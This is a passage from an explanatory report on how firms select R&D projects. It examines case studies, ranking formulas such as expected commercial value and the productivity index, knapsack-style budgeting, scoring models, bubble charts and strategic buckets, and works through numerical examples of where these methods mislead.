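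The manager's opinion supports the second explanation. He thought the group's methods were still too simple, and the group became more interested in optimization again as staff time became scarcer. But more teaching would not have made the round-number estimates more precise or removed the ties. The academics had also built the model, so they had a reason to prefer blaming a lack of time rather than a lack of benefit. They acknowledge that nobody tried to measure the costs and benefits of making full use of the model. Maher and Rubenstein's results slightly favour the first explanation, since how the capital goods firm introduced its model seemed to matter less than whether people valued its data.

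The manager estimated that he got about 80% of what he had wanted, all of it without the optimizer. But he had championed the project, and the main evidence that decisions improved is that one proposal won quick approval. A stronger test would be whether vehicle projects later adopted more than half of the group's technologies.

### A cash-flow model at a car-parts supplier

BMW's difficulties arose in a single engineering group. *The Implementation of a Cash-Flow-Based Mathematical R&D Project Selection Model* describes an attempt to use optimization at two levels of a large supplier that sells parts directly to carmakers. The researchers worked with the firm to develop a linear optimization model for choosing among customer projects based on cash flows, then looked for obstacles to using it. They concluded that the operating levels could apply the model, but that applying it higher up would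 take a major effort because of the complexity of the firm and its products.

This is a problem for optimization because senior managers decide how to divide money among different parts of a business, and that decision involves the most combinations. A local manager may be able to compare a handful of similar projects without a program. The result also concerns whether a firm can use a model, which doesn't establish that using it leads to better choices of projects.

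### SmithKline Beecham's new process

The strongest favourable case comes from the drug company SmithKline Beecham. Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin described it in *Harvard Business Review* in 1998, and Rick Mitchell summarized their article for R&D Today, the website of a research management association. Project leaders had been competing for money by arguing for projects that only they fully understood, and one manager complained that the figures could be manipulated.

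The new process had three steps. First, each team had to prepare four plans: one to continue as before, one with more money, one with less, and one that closed the project but saved as much as possible of what the team had learned. A lecture on the case from HSTalks, a publisher of recorded talks, gives the example of a team that would develop a drug as an injection but not as a pill. Senior managers approved the list of plans before anyone estimated their value, so they could not ask for a different plan later.

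Next, the company valued all the plans in the same way. According to the lecture, an independent team did the analysis, so project leaders could no longer pick whichever method made their own project look best. The analysts used decision trees, which set out the possible results of each stage with their probabilities, and gave each project a high and a low value. Senior managers debated these figures until they were satisfied. The analysts then put together the portfolio they thought best and took it to the managers for a decision. The lecturer calls this last step optimization, but does not specify a mathematical program.

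Sharpe and Keelin forecast very large gains. They claimed that an effort costing several million dollars raised the portfolio's expected value by $2.6 billion, according to *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013), and Mitchell reports their projection of a threefold improvement in return on assets. The company estimated the new portfolio's value from the kind of valuations it had used to choose that portfolio, so any optimism in them would have inflated the estimated gain. The 2013 article also warns that it is very difficult to prove that good portfolio management improves a company's financial results.

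SmithKline Beecham's later record doesn't settle whether the changes to its research portfolio worked. The company merged with Glaxo Wellcome in 2000, and the combined company's chief executive later acknowledged that both firms had been stumbling in drug development at the time, according to a press story excerpted in Isegoria's *Bureaucracy Buster?* (2006). One would expect better from a company that had recently transformed its portfolio, but drugs take many years to develop, and the better choices might not have paid off by then.

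Even if the whole $2.6 billion was real, the optimizer may have contributed very little of it. Take a company with a budget of 10 and two drug projects, where "worth" again means income before subtracting costs:

| Plan | Cost | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X, as planned | 6 | 14 |
| Drug Y, as planned | 6 | 13 |
| Drug Y, injection only | 4 | 11 |

If each team offers only its original plan, the company can afford only one project, and the best portfolio any optimizer can find is X alone, worth 14. If the second team also offers the smaller plan, the company can fund it together with X, for a total of 25. The extra 11 comes from asking for another plan and valuing it. Which plans to fund is then clear from the table, without an optimizer.

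With twenty projects and four plans each, there are about a trillion possible portfolios (4²⁰), too many for a committee to check. But a manager could start every project at its minimal plan, rank the possible increases by value added per dollar, and fund them in that order. Like other ranked lists, this usually works well when each item is small relative to the budget, provided that each increase to a project adds less value per dollar than the one before. SmithKline Beecham could have measured the optimizer's contribution by making this list from the same valuations and comparing the two portfolios. Without that comparison, the company's gains are evidence for asking teams for several plans and valuing them consistently, but only weak evidence for optimization.

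## How do firms rank projects by money?

The simplest way to rank projects by money is to list them by net present value (NPV) and fund them from the top until the budget runs out. Better methods also account for the chance of failure and divide each project's value by the amount it uses of the firm's scarce resource. When each project is small relative to the budget, a list made this way comes close to the best possible portfolio, so an optimizer adds little. But some formulas that firms and their advisers use contain mistakes that can put projects in the wrong order.

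### Ranking by NPV

Project teams usually calculate an NPV for their business case, so ranking projects by NPV takes little extra work. Cooper and Edgett find several faults in this method. A plain NPV is the project's value if the plan works, so a long shot with an NPV of 50 ranks above a near-certainty with an NPV of 30. It also treats development as one all-or-nothing commitment, although the firm can stop at a gate. The ranking leaves out strategy. It also ignores how much of the budget each project uses, so one huge project can push out several smaller ones that would have earned more in total.

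### English China Clay's formula

Cooper and colleagues found a better measure, expected commercial value (ECV), in use at the minerals company English China Clay. It comes from a decision tree in which the firm launches the product only if the technology works, and a launched product may still fail to sell. The formula is

ECV = (NPV × Pcs × SI − C) × Pts − D

where Pcs is the probability of commercial success once the product works, Pts is the probability of technical success, C is the cost of launch (including capital), D is the remaining cost of development, and SI is a score for strategic importance. "NPV" here means future earnings discounted to today, before subtracting C or D.

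A project might have an NPV of 40 in this sense, a commercial probability of 0.5, a technical probability of 0.6, a launch cost of 5, a development cost of 3 and a strategic score of 1. If the firm launches the project, it expects to earn 40 × 0.5 = 20 and pays 5, which leaves 15. The probability of reaching launch is 0.6, so the launch is worth 15 × 0.6 = 9 today. The firm pays the development cost of 3 whether or not it launches, so the ECV is 9 − 3 = 6.

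Multiplying 40 by both probabilities and then subtracting both costs would give 12 − 5 − 3 = 4. That subtracts the launch cost in every case, but the firm pays it only if the product works.

The formula allows for only one stopping point, but real projects often have more. If the firm could spend 1 of the 3 on a prototype, and stop there if the technology failed, the project would be worth −1 + 0.6 × (15 − 2) = 6.8.

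One executive objected that multiplying two very uncertain probabilities "will always unfairly punish the more venturesome projects". The multiplication is correct, and a large payoff can make up for a venturesome project's low odds. But errors in the two estimates compound. If managers put both probabilities at 0.5 when each should be 0.6, they get 0.25 instead of 0.36 and understate the expected income by almost a third.

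The strategic score is harder to defend. English China Clay gave each project a score of 1, 2 or 3 and multiplied its income by that score. In the example, tripling the score from 1 to 3 multiplies the ECV by five, from 6 to 30, because the costs stay the same. With a score above 1, the ECV is no longer the amount the firm expects to earn. The score can even make an expected loss look like a gain. A project with an NPV of 10, and otherwise the same figures, has an ECV of −3 with a score of 1 and +3 with a score of 3.

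A firm may have good reason to accept a loss of 3 to enter a new market. But the multiplier adds 24 to the larger project and only 6 to the smaller one, even if both open the same market. It also leaves out the value of what the firm learns about the market from a product that fails there. Adding the same sum of money to both projects for entering the market would be clearer. Managers would then have to defend an amount, which is easier to challenge than a score of 3.

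### Value per unit of the scarcest resource

English China Clay's projects needed a lot of capital, so it divided each project's ECV by its capital cost and ranked the projects by this ratio. A firm that is short of chemists could divide by work-months instead, and a firm with a tight R&D budget could divide by R&D dollars.

Cooper and Sommer (2023), in *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development*, describe a simplified version of a real portfolio review at a company they call Clay Products. The company's six new-product projects needed $2.6 million a quarter, but the budget was $1.5 million.

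| Project | NPV ($ million) | Cost per quarter ($ million) | NPV ÷ quarterly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Opaque Sheet | 5.7 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| PE Filler-1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| Mineral Replacement | 2.8 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| Drilling Fluid | 5.8 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Cosmetic Grade | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Adsorbant-100 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Ranking by NPV would mean funding Drilling Fluid and Super-Opaque Sheet, which use the whole budget and have a joint NPV of $11.5 million. Ranking by the ratio means funding the first three projects in the table, skipping Drilling Fluid because only $0.2 million is left, and funding Cosmetic Grade, for a total NPV of $14.1 million. Clay Products funded these four and put Drilling Fluid on hold, although Drilling Fluid had the largest NPV of the six. No other set that fits the budget has a higher total, so an optimizer would have picked the same four.

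### How much an optimizer would add

Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing what to carry under a weight limit. When projects are all-or-nothing, funding them in ranked order loses at most what the leftover money would have earned in the first project that did not fit. Each dollar already spent earns at least as much as a leftover dollar would have, so the share of the best possible value that is lost can't exceed the share of the budget left over. If no project costs more than 2 percent of the budget, the loss is less than 2 percent. Ranking did so badly in the three-project example at the start of the report because two-fifths of the budget was left over.

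*An Improved FPTAS for 0-1 Knapsack* (2019) uses a similar bound, that the ratio rule misses the best total by at most the value of the largest single item. In computer tests reported in *Large W limit of the knapsack problem* (2021), the rule also came close to the best total when there were many items. If the limit is much larger than any one item, choosing a slightly worse item rarely leaves no room for a better one.

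*Appendix A Ranking by benefit-cost ratio*, part of ATAP's Australian guidelines for transport projects, gives an example where the order does matter. A government has $100 million left and three projects next in line. Project A costs $50 million and returns 4.0 times its cost, B costs $100 million and returns 3.5 times, and C costs $50 million and returns 2.0 times. If the government follows the list, it funds A, can't afford B, and funds C, for benefits of $300 million. B alone would have brought $350 million. Losing $50 million in benefits is serious if $100 million is the whole budget. But if the government had already spent $900 million on projects ranked above A, those projects would have returned at least $3.6 billion, and the loss would be little more than 1 percent of the total. A planner could also find the better choice by hand, trying a few combinations near the cut-off.

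The case for using an optimizer is stronger when a firm is short of two resources. Suppose a firm has 100 units of capital, 100 staff-months and plenty of projects of two kinds, each worth 10. One kind takes 1 unit of capital and 9 staff-months, and the other takes 9 units of capital and 1 staff-month. If the firm ranks projects by value per unit of capital, it funds eleven of the first kind and then has staff for only one of the second, for a total value of 120. Ten of each kind would use up both resources and be worth 200. Making projects smaller would not help, because every project here is already small. A manager would probably notice 80 units of unspent capital, but the right mix is harder to see when there are five scarce resources or when projects depend on one another.

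Rankings also exaggerate small differences. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Group-Based Resource Allocation Model for the Fractional Knapsack Problem*, considers two projects of equal value and almost equal cost when a firm has money for only the cheaper one. A tiny change in the cost estimates switches all the money from one project to the other. This makes almost no difference to the firm, but one team loses its project. Chakraborty suggests grouping similar projects and dividing money equally within the group at the cut-off. If the projects in that group have equal values and cost between 9.5 and 10.5 each, equal division loses at most 5 percent of the group's full value. A firm that can't partly fund a project could treat the group as tied and choose on other grounds, such as which team is free.

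Most of the benefit of ranking projects may come from having a consistent order. In *Value of information in portfolio decision analysis*, Keisler (2004) used simulated portfolios to compare several ways of choosing projects against funding them at random. Ranking projects by expected NPV per dollar of cost often added more value than the costlier step of refining the estimates. Random funding is an easy benchmark to beat, though, and a firm whose managers already choose fairly well would gain less. Keisler also tested funding any project whose ratio passed a fixed threshold, which suits firms that decide at gates because managers can apply it to one project at a time. This rule was useful but not robust. A firm can run out of money before better projects arrive if it sets the threshold too low, or leave money unspent if it sets it too high.

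### Two versions of the productivity index

Cooper and colleagues found a close relative of ECV, the productivity index, at an American medical products firm and a British nuclear firm. Their 1997 formula is

PI = (ECV × Pts − R&D) ÷ R&D

where R&D is the development money still to be spent. ECV has a different meaning here from English China Clay's. It is the expected discounted cash flow if the technology works, before subtracting R&D. For the project above, this is 15, so the index is (15 × 0.6 − 3) ÷ 3 = 2. English China Clay's ECV of 6 divided by the development cost of 3 is also 2. The two methods give the same ranking if R&D money is the scarce resource and every project has a strategic score of 1.

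The later chapter by Cooper and Edgett gives the index as ECV × Pts ÷ R&D, with ECV already net of remaining R&D costs. The same project now scores (15 − 3) × 0.6 ÷ 3 = 2.4. Subtracting the R&D cost before multiplying by the chance of technical success amounts to assuming that the firm gets its R&D money back if the technology fails.

This favours risky projects, and it can change their order. Both projects below have 10 left to spend on R&D.

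| | Chance of technical success | Value if the technology works | 1997 index | Later index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer project | 0.8 | 40 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Riskier project | 0.3 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Firms usually spend the R&D money whether or not the technology works, and in that case the 1997 version is right. The later version can give a positive score to a project that loses money on average. If the riskier project's chance of success were 0.05, the firm would spend 10 for an expected return of 5, so the 1997 index would be −0.5 and the later one +0.45. A firm that buys software or hires a consultant to calculate a "productivity index" should therefore ask which formula is used.

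### Recalculating the index during development

An index calculated at approval goes out of date, so Cooper and Sommer propose recalculating it throughout development. They divide the project's NPV by the dollars or person-days still needed to finish it. They exclude money already spent because stopping the project would not recover it.

Firms expect their estimates to improve as a project proceeds. Early sales figures may be guesses by the sales staff, while later ones can draw on customers' reactions to working prototypes. Armstrong, an American manufacturer, built six successive prototypes of a seamless acoustic ceiling and tested each with users, which gave it better estimates of sales and manufacturing cost. The errors can be large, as at Procter & Gamble, where forecasts averaged less than half the net present value that products actually achieved.

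In a fictional example, a one-year project starts with an index of $16,700 per person-day, which would fit an NPV of $5 million and 300 person-days of work. If everything goes to plan, the index rises because less work remains for the same payoff. With 150 person-days left, it would be about $33,300. In the example, customers are unenthusiastic about early prototypes in month seven and some tasks take longer than forecast, so the index dips and managers call an immediate review.

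Suppose the NPV has fallen to $3 million and 200 days of work remain. The index is then $15,000 a day, only 10 percent below its starting figure but less than half the planned figure for that date. Managers who compared it with the starting figure would miss most of the shortfall. Even so, they should continue the project if no waiting project has a higher index.

The index also depends heavily on an honest estimate of the remaining work. A team that reports every month that it has twenty days of work left keeps a very high index. Cooper and Sommer say that a team with a history of lateness will probably keep running late, so a firm could scale up each team's estimate by its past overruns.

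The Clay Products figures don't quite follow this definition, because they divide by the cost per quarter instead of the total remaining cost. Two projects that each cost $0.5 million a quarter and have an NPV of $5 million would both score 10 in that table, even if one needs one more quarter and the other needs four. Under the definition, they would score 10 and 2.5.

Cooper and Sommer also describe the index as an approximate measure of risk against reward, but it can be the same for a safe project and a risky one. A firm that spends 3 for a certain return of 9 has an index of 2, and so does a firm that spends 3 for a one-in-ten chance of 90. Their evidence on whether recalculation improves portfolios consists of examples from their research and consulting, and they don't compare firms that do it with firms that don't.

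### Averaging ranks at Company G

Some firms rank projects by several measures at once. Company G, a supplier of telecommunications hardware described by Cooper and colleagues, used three: the internal rate of return (IRR), which is the discount rate at which a project's NPV would be zero; the NPV after all remaining costs; and a score from 1 to 5 for strategic importance. The company multiplied the IRR and NPV each by the probability of technical success, ranked the projects on each measure, and averaged the three ranks.

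| Project | IRR × Pts | NPV × Pts | Strategic importance | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 16.0 (2) | 8.0 (2) | 5 (1) | 1.67 |
| Epsilon | 10.8 (4) | 18.0 (1) | 4 (2) | 2.33 |
| Delta | 11.1 (3) | 7.8 (3) | 2 (4) | 3.33 |
| Omega | 18.7 (1) | 5.1 (4) | 1 (6) | 3.67 |
| Gamma | 9.0 (6) | 4.5 (5) | 3 (3) | 4.67 |
| Beta | 10.5 (5) | 1.4 (6) | 2 (4) | 5.00 |

Cooper and colleagues praise the method's simplicity and invite readers to find a better ranking. They acknowledge that it ignores scarce resources and the balance of the portfolio. Another problem is that a project's rank can depend on unrelated projects. Delta is ahead of Omega in the table. If the firm drops Beta and Gamma, the two weakest projects, Omega moves up two places on strategic importance and Delta only one. Both then average 3.00, although neither project has changed. Dropping Beta alone also makes them tie,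 at 3.33.

Replacing Beta with a different weak project can put Omega ahead of Delta. Suppose the new project scores 12 on adjusted IRR, 1 on adjusted NPV and 1 on strategic importance. It pushes Delta down to fourth on IRR but leaves Omega first, and the average ranks become 3.67 for Delta and 3.33 for Omega. If the firm has money for only three projects, the choice between Delta and Omega depends on which weak proposal is on the list, and a team that understood this could submit one to help its own project.

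Ranks also don't show how large the differences between projects are. Epsilon's adjusted NPV is 10 higher than Alpha's, and Alpha's is 0.2 higher than Delta's, but each gap counts as one place. Two of the three ranks also depend on the same forecasts, because both IRR and NPV are calculated from them.

Company G adjusts for technical risk by multiplying a project's IRR by its probability of technical success, which has the same fault as the later productivity index. Suppose a project costs 10 and has an even chance of working, in which case it pays 12 a year later. Its IRR if it works is 20 percent, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 10 percent. But the firm spends 10 for an expected income of 6, a loss of 40 percent. The firm should multiply the income by the probability before calculating the return.

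## How do scoring models, bubble charts and strategic buckets work?

Ranking projects by financial value leaves out much of what managers care about, and early in a project the figures may be little better than guesses. Many firms therefore use other tools alongside a financial ranking or instead of it. A scoring model combines managers' ratings of each project into a weighted total and ranks projects by that total, though the order depends heavily on how the firm builds its scales. A bubble chart plots every project on two axes so that managers can see the mix, but it doesn't rank the projects. A strategic bucket is a sum set aside in advance for one category of project, and projects in that category compete for it. Buckets fix the mix before anyone compares projects, which helps when a firm can't trust comparisons between categories but loses the firm money when those comparisons are reliable.

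### Hoechst's nineteen questions

Cooper and colleagues met many managers who said their firms used scoring models. Some of these models had badly chosen criteria, and others caused trouble in meetings, so they often fell into disuse. One of the best the researchers had seen was at the American arm of Hoechst, which spent several years wording and testing its questions. Managers there rated each project from 1 to 10 on 19 criteria, grouped into five factors:

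- Reward (3 criteria): cash flow over five years, time to pay back the money spent before start-up, and time until start-up.
- Business strategy fit (2): how well the project matches the strategy, and how much it would matter to the business.
- Strategic leverage (4): how well the firm can protect the product from imitators, whether it opens up new fields, how long it will last in the market, and how much it helps other parts of the company.
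- Probability of commercial success (6): market need, market growth, competition, the firm's skill at developing applications, how predictable the commercial assumptions are, and regulatory or political effects.
- Probability of technical success (4): the size of the technical gap, the project's complexity, the firm's existing skills, and whether people and facilities are available.

Hoechst also defined ratings of 1, 4, 7 and 10 on every scale. In Cooper and Edgett's version, the scale for existing skills runs from "new to us" to "widely practiced in company". Two managers who disagree about a rating can then argue about how many of the company's chemists know the technique, rather than about what the number means.

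Hoechst added up the ratings within each factor, then combined the five totals using weights. The table shows a similar calculation for two invented projects with invented weights, using the average rating in each factor instead of the total. The individual ratings are in brackets, in the order of the list above. A 10 is always the most favourable rating.

| Factor | Weight | Tougher floor paint | Self-repairing coating |
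|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 30% | 7 (3, 9, 9) | 5 (10, 3, 2) |
| Strategy fit | 15% | 5 (8, 2) | 9 (8, 10) |
| Strategic leverage | 15% | 3 (3, 1, 4, 4) | 8 (9, 10, 8, 5) |
| Commercial success | 20% | 7 (9, 4, 4, 10, 9, 6) | 5 (6, 9, 7, 2, 2, 4) |
| Technical success | 20% | 9 (9, 9, 10, 8) | 2 (1, 2, 3, 2) |
| Score out of 100 | | 65 | 54.5 |

For the paint, the calculation is 0.3 × 7 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.5, or 65 out of 100.

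Hoechst's cut-off at a gate was half the maximum score, so both projects would pass. This cut-off isn't high, since a project with a 5 on every question, just below the middle of the scale, scores exactly 50. But senior managers also considered other things at the gate. Straight afterwards they held a portfolio review, where they compared the scores of newly approved projects with those of projects already under way.

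They also regularly chose some active projects to finish quickly, and gave them all the people and money those projects could use. That requires some order of priority among projects that have all passed. Managers at another leading firm saw no need for a ranking, because in their view a project was funded, on hold or dead.

The paint's lead over the coating depends on the weights. If management took 10 percentage points from reward and 5 from each of the two probabilities, and added 10 to each of the strategic factors, the coating would win by 63 to 58. Both sets of weights seem reasonable for a company that wants to grow. A manager who already knows the ratings can therefore choose the winner by arguing about the weights, so it is safer to set the weights before anyone rates a project.

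A firm can also set weights without meaning to. If it added up all 19 ratings, the six questions on commercial success would supply up to 60 of the 190 possible points, and the two on strategy fit only 20.

### Adding and multiplying

When a firm adds up a project's ratings, strengths can offset almost any weakness. If the self-repairing coating had the lowest possible rating on all four technical questions, it would still score 52.5 and pass, although the firm would have almost no chance of developing it.

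With the weights in the table, a project outside the company's strategy could get onto Hoechst's active list. A project with a 1 on all six strategy questions and a 7 on the other thirteen scores 52. Cooper and colleagues thought this inconceivable, since six of the 19 questions concern strategy. Reckitt & Colman had a more reliable safeguard. Its managers first checked each project against a list of conditions, with strategic fit at the top, dropped any that failed one, and scored only the rest. A firm could add a minimum chance of technical success to such a list.

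Another option is to multiply the ratings, so that one very low rating greatly lowers the whole score. In *Computational Analysis of Scoring Models for R and D Project Selection*, Moore and Baker (1969) noted that many writers recommended multiplying because it spreads the projects over a wider range of scores, but they found that adding had important advantages.

Nineteen ratings from 1 to 10 have a sum between 19 and 190, but their product can be anything from 1 to 10¹⁹. One problem with this wider range is that much of it comes from small differences at the bottom of a scale. Changing a rating from 1 to 2 doubles the product, whereas changing it from 9 to 10 raises it by only 11 percent. If a committee can't decide between a 1 and a 2 on one minor question, its choice could move a project a long way up or down the list.

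Multiplying makes sense for reward and probability, because expected income is their product. Suppose a long shot rates 10 for reward and 2 for probability, and a steadier project rates 5 for both. The long shot scores higher if the ratings are added (12 to 10), but lower if they are multiplied (20 to 25). The product is the better guide if a 10 for reward means twice as much money as a 5, and a 2 for probability means two-fifths the chance of a 5. Hoechst's ratings don't work like that, because a skill that is "new to us" doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

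Moore and Baker thought the most serious fault of scoring models was that people built them rather arbitrarily, without realizing how much their choices affected the results. They compared the models' rankings with those from a profitability index and a linear program. The rankings agreed more or less closely depending on details such as the number of steps on a scale, the width of each step, and how the project data were distributed.

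Suppose project J would earn $9 million and project K $3 million, and K rates one point higher on the only other criterion. If each step on the profit scale covers $10 million, both projects get a 1 for profit and K ranks higher. If the first four steps end at $2 million, $4 million, $8 million and $16 million, J gets a 4 and K a 2, and J comes out one point ahead. In a firm where most projects earn less than $10 million, the $10 million steps give most projects the same profit score, so the scores show almost nothing about how their profits differ.

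Moore and Baker compared scoring models against other models, so their results don't show which scoring models pick successful projects. A firm that wants the same ranking as a profitability index can use the index itself. Crude weights can also predict surprisingly well. But the results are a good reason for a firm to rescore its projects on other sensible scales and trust the ranking only where the order stays the same.

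### Halos and large projects

The Royal Bank of Canada had gradually cut its list of criteria to five. Its managers had noticed a halo effect, in which a project that scored high on one criterion tended to score high on many of the others.

This could happen for two reasons. The first is that some criteria go together. A firm that already has the skills for a project probably has the people and equipment too, so the extra questions add little and dropping them saves time. The second is that raters may give high marks on everything to a project they like. Asking fewer questions does not fix this, because they can inflate five ratings as easily as nineteen. In Hoechst's system, an extra point on every question adds 10 points to the total, almost the whole gap between the paint and the coating. A firm could reduce the problem by having chemists rate the technical questions and salespeople the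 commercial ones, without seeing each other's answers.

In another firm's scoring model, larger projects tended to rank highest. This is likely whenever a criterion measures an absolute amount, as Hoechst's questions about total cash flow and impact on the business do. Cooper and colleagues point out that dividing each score by the project's R&D spending would have moved some small, efficient projects up the list.

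Dividing by cost works well for money values, but less well for scores. A large project can be worth a hundred times as much as a small one, yet scores that pass Hoechst's cut-off all lie between 50 and 100. Suppose the floor paint costs $0.5 million and the self-repairing coating costs $5 million. The paint gets 130 points per million dollars and the coating 10.9. That is a twelvefold difference, and the difference in cost alone accounts for a factor of ten. A firm that ranked this way would fund nearly all its cheap projects first. Many firms in the study already had too many cheap projects, because they picked quick, easy product updates while more significant projects waited. It would be safer to leave the total score undivided and change the cash flow criterion to rate cash flow per dollar of R&D instead of total cash flow.

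Even Hoechst's managers doubted that the scores were precise. One compared scoring to measuring a soft banana "with a micrometer". A difference of two or three points between projects probably means nothing, but it still determines their order in the ranked list.

Cooper and Sommer still recommended a scorecard with several criteria in 2023, so the method has lasted despite these faults. Firms that rely on scoring have also tended to rate their own portfolios higher than firms that rely on financial methods rate theirs.

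### Company T's bubble chart

The total score hides how different the two coatings are. The paint is a safe project with a small payoff, while the self-repairing coating will probably fail but could be very valuable. A bubble chart plots reward and probability of success on separate axes, so these projects would appear in opposite corners.

Cooper and colleagues give the example of Company T, a division of a major chemical company. Its chart had NPV on one axis and the probability of technical success on the other. The NPV already allowed for commercial risk, so using the overall probability of success would have counted that risk twice. Each project was a circle whose size showed how much the company was spending on it that year. Shading showed the product line, and colour showed how soon the product would launch, from red for an imminent launch to blue for an early-stage project. The chart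 had four quadrants:

| Quadrant | Chance of technical success | Reward | At Company T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearls | High | High | Two projects, one of them well funded |
| Oysters | Low | High | Three projects, none with much money |
| Bread and butter | High | Low | More than half of all spending |
| White elephants | Low | Low | A third of the projects and about a quarter of all spending |

This left less than about a quarter of the money for the five projects that could bring in a lot. Cooper and Edgett add that this was a poor mix for a division trying to grow fast. They thought it had too many white elephants, spent too much on bread and butter, and spent too little on oysters. A division winding down a mature business could reasonably have spent half its money on bread and butter.

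A chart like this is useful in an argument about a new project. If the budget is fixed, so is the total area of the circles, and a manager who wants to add a circle has to remove or shrink others. The chart can also lead a firm to cut projects. A manager at one firm said that half its projects, including some of the big ones, turned out to be in the wrong quadrants, and that the firm had halved its list of projects by the end of the year. The manager gave no figures on whether the remaining projects did better as a result.

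Other firms drew the chart differently:

- Some business units at 3M estimated a range for both NPV and probability, and drew each project as an ellipse covering both ranges. On their chart, a large shape means an uncertain project, not an expensive one.
- Procter & Gamble was experimenting with a three-dimensional version, with NPV, time to launch and the probability of commercial success as its axes. It simulated thousands of scenarios to find the range of each project's NPV, and marked the range with a bar through the project's sphere.
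- Reckitt & Colman plotted how attractive a product concept was against how easy it would be to carry out. Both axes came from scored questions, so managers could use the chart before they had reliable financial forecasts.
- Specialty Minerals used five of the seven factors in its scoring model to place projects on the chart. This saved work, but it also meant that any mistakes in the scores carried over.

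Managers also looked at simpler charts. One chart at Company T showed when its products would launch. The company was spending 35 percent of its money on four projects due within a year and another 30 percent on four due the year after. Nearly every firm in the study had pie charts of spending by type of project.

### What a chart cannot decide

A project's quadrant does not determine whether it is worth funding. Suppose the quadrants are divided at a 50 percent probability of success and a reward of $5 million, where reward means income before subtracting development costs. A project with a 45 percent chance of earning $4.5 million is a white elephant, while one with a 90 percent chance of earning $1 million is bread and butter. But the white elephant has an expected income of about $2 million, against $0.9 million for the other, so the firm should prefer it if both cost the same to develop.

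The chart also hides correlations between projects. Two oysters that would fail together look just like two independent ones.

Even if every circle is in the right place, managers still have to decide what mix of projects they want. Company T's mix was obviously lopsided, but the problem is usually harder to see. A portfolio manager at Hewlett-Packard wished for rules of thumb about the best balance, like those that investors in shares have. Company G, the telecommunications supplier, used its charts to check the balance after ranking its projects, but it was unclear whether the company would cancel any of them if the balance was wrong.

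Some firms had too many charts. One executive, who had more than a dozen to look through, complained of "Maps, endless maps!" Reckitt & Colman tried using its charts at gate meetings and stopped because they added to the confusion. The Royal Bank gave up on the same idea after a few attempts. Charts of the whole portfolio were probably unsuited to gate meetings, which deal with one project at a time.

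No published experiment seems to have tested whether risk-reward charts help managers choose better R&D projects. The closest one tested an older business chart, the BCG matrix, which sorts a company's existing businesses into four groups such as "stars" and "dogs". Armstrong and Brodie (1994), in *Effects of Portfolio Planning Methods on Decision Making*, asked 1,015 people in six countries to imagine they were managers choosing between an investment that would double their money and one that would lose half of it. Information about the matrix made participants more likely to choose the worse investment. Of those who saw the matrix, 64 percent chose the worse investment, as did 87 percent of those who used the matrix in their analysis.

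The result is striking because the profits made the better choice clear. But the 87 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants chose whether to use the matrix, and those who did may have been paying less attention to profit anyway. In *Portfolio Planning Methods* (2004), a reply to a critic, Armstrong and Brodie agreed that their study was flawed and that managers probably misuse such methods.

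The result also may not apply to Company T's chart. The BCG matrix sorts businesses by the attractiveness of their market and their position in it, so it can draw attention away from profit, whereas Company T's chart shows expected profit on one axis. But the quadrants of Company T's chart have catchy names too, and a manager could easily turn down a "white elephant" without checking what it was worth. A fair test would be to give one group of managers a table of figures for a set of projects and another group a chart of the same figures, then compare the value of the portfolios they picked.

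### Setting the money aside first

Charts show managers the mix they have. With strategic buckets, managers choose the mix they want and give each part of it a budget. Cooper and colleagues describe a procedure pieced together from several firms, so perhaps no single company followed all of it:

1. Senior managers agree on the business's strategy.
2. They decide how to split the money in several ways, for example by product line, by type of project, by region, or by how new the technology and the market are to the firm.
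3. They combine these splits into a handful of buckets, each with a target for spending.
4. They sort the existing projects into the buckets and compare current spending with the targets.
5. They rank the projects in each bucket, by a financial measure or a score, and fund them from the top until the bucket is empty.

If a bucket has too many projects, managers can cancel some immediately or make it harder for new projects of that type to get approved.

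Honeywell-AlliedSignal used a simpler version with three buckets, in effect running three separate portfolios. One was for fundamental research and new technology platforms, one for new products, and one for maintenance, which included technical support and product improvements.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the method with four buckets (in $ million):

| Bucket | Target | Cost of all the projects listed |
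|---|---|---|
| New products, line A | 8.7 | 20.1 |
| New products, line B | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| Maintenance, lines A and B | 10.8 | 15.1 |
| Cost reductions, all products | 7.8 | About 10 |

Line A has eight projects, but the top four already cost $8.4 million, so the other four have to wait. Line B has only four projects, so the firm can fund them all and have $5.8 million left.

The next two projects in line A would cost $4.6 million together, so line B's spare money could pay for both. But moving the money would put spending on line A above the firm's target, and keeping to the target would leave the money unspent while two projects wait. The firm could also ask its scientists for more ideas for line B. This is probably the most useful response, because a gap this large suggests that the firm doesn't have enough projects to carry out its strategy for that line.

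The line A projects that don't get funded need a decision too. Managers don't like killing a decent project, so they put it on hold, and some firms had far more projects on hold than active ones. English China Clay limited holds to three months, after which managers had to fund the project or kill it. Cooper and colleagues note that the limit also made managers look harder for money for good projects.

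### Ranking first at the Royal Bank

One division of the Royal Bank of Canada worked in the opposite order. A planning exercise gave each of its twelve product groups a mission, such as "maintain and defend". Separately, the bank scored all its new-product projects, ranked them in a single list, and set the cutoff where the money ran out.

Managers then added up what each product group would get, as a percentage of revenue, and compared the totals with the groups' missions. If a group meant only to defend its position was getting a large share, they removed some of its projects and repeated the ranking. They needed several rounds to reach a list that everyone accepted. Cooper and colleagues found this method easier to use than strategic buckets, and less work for senior managers.

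It also shows managers how much value they give up to follow their strategy. Suppose a firm has 10 to spend on four projects that cost 5 each. Two are quick upgrades worth 12 and 11, and two are long-term technology platforms worth 8 and 6. If the firm splits its money equally between two buckets, it funds the best upgrade and the best platform, for a total of 20. If it uses the Royal Bank's order, it starts with both upgrades, for a total of 23, and managers then see that they have no long-term work. They can also see that swapping the weaker upgrade for the better platform would lower the total by 3, and decide whether to make the swap.

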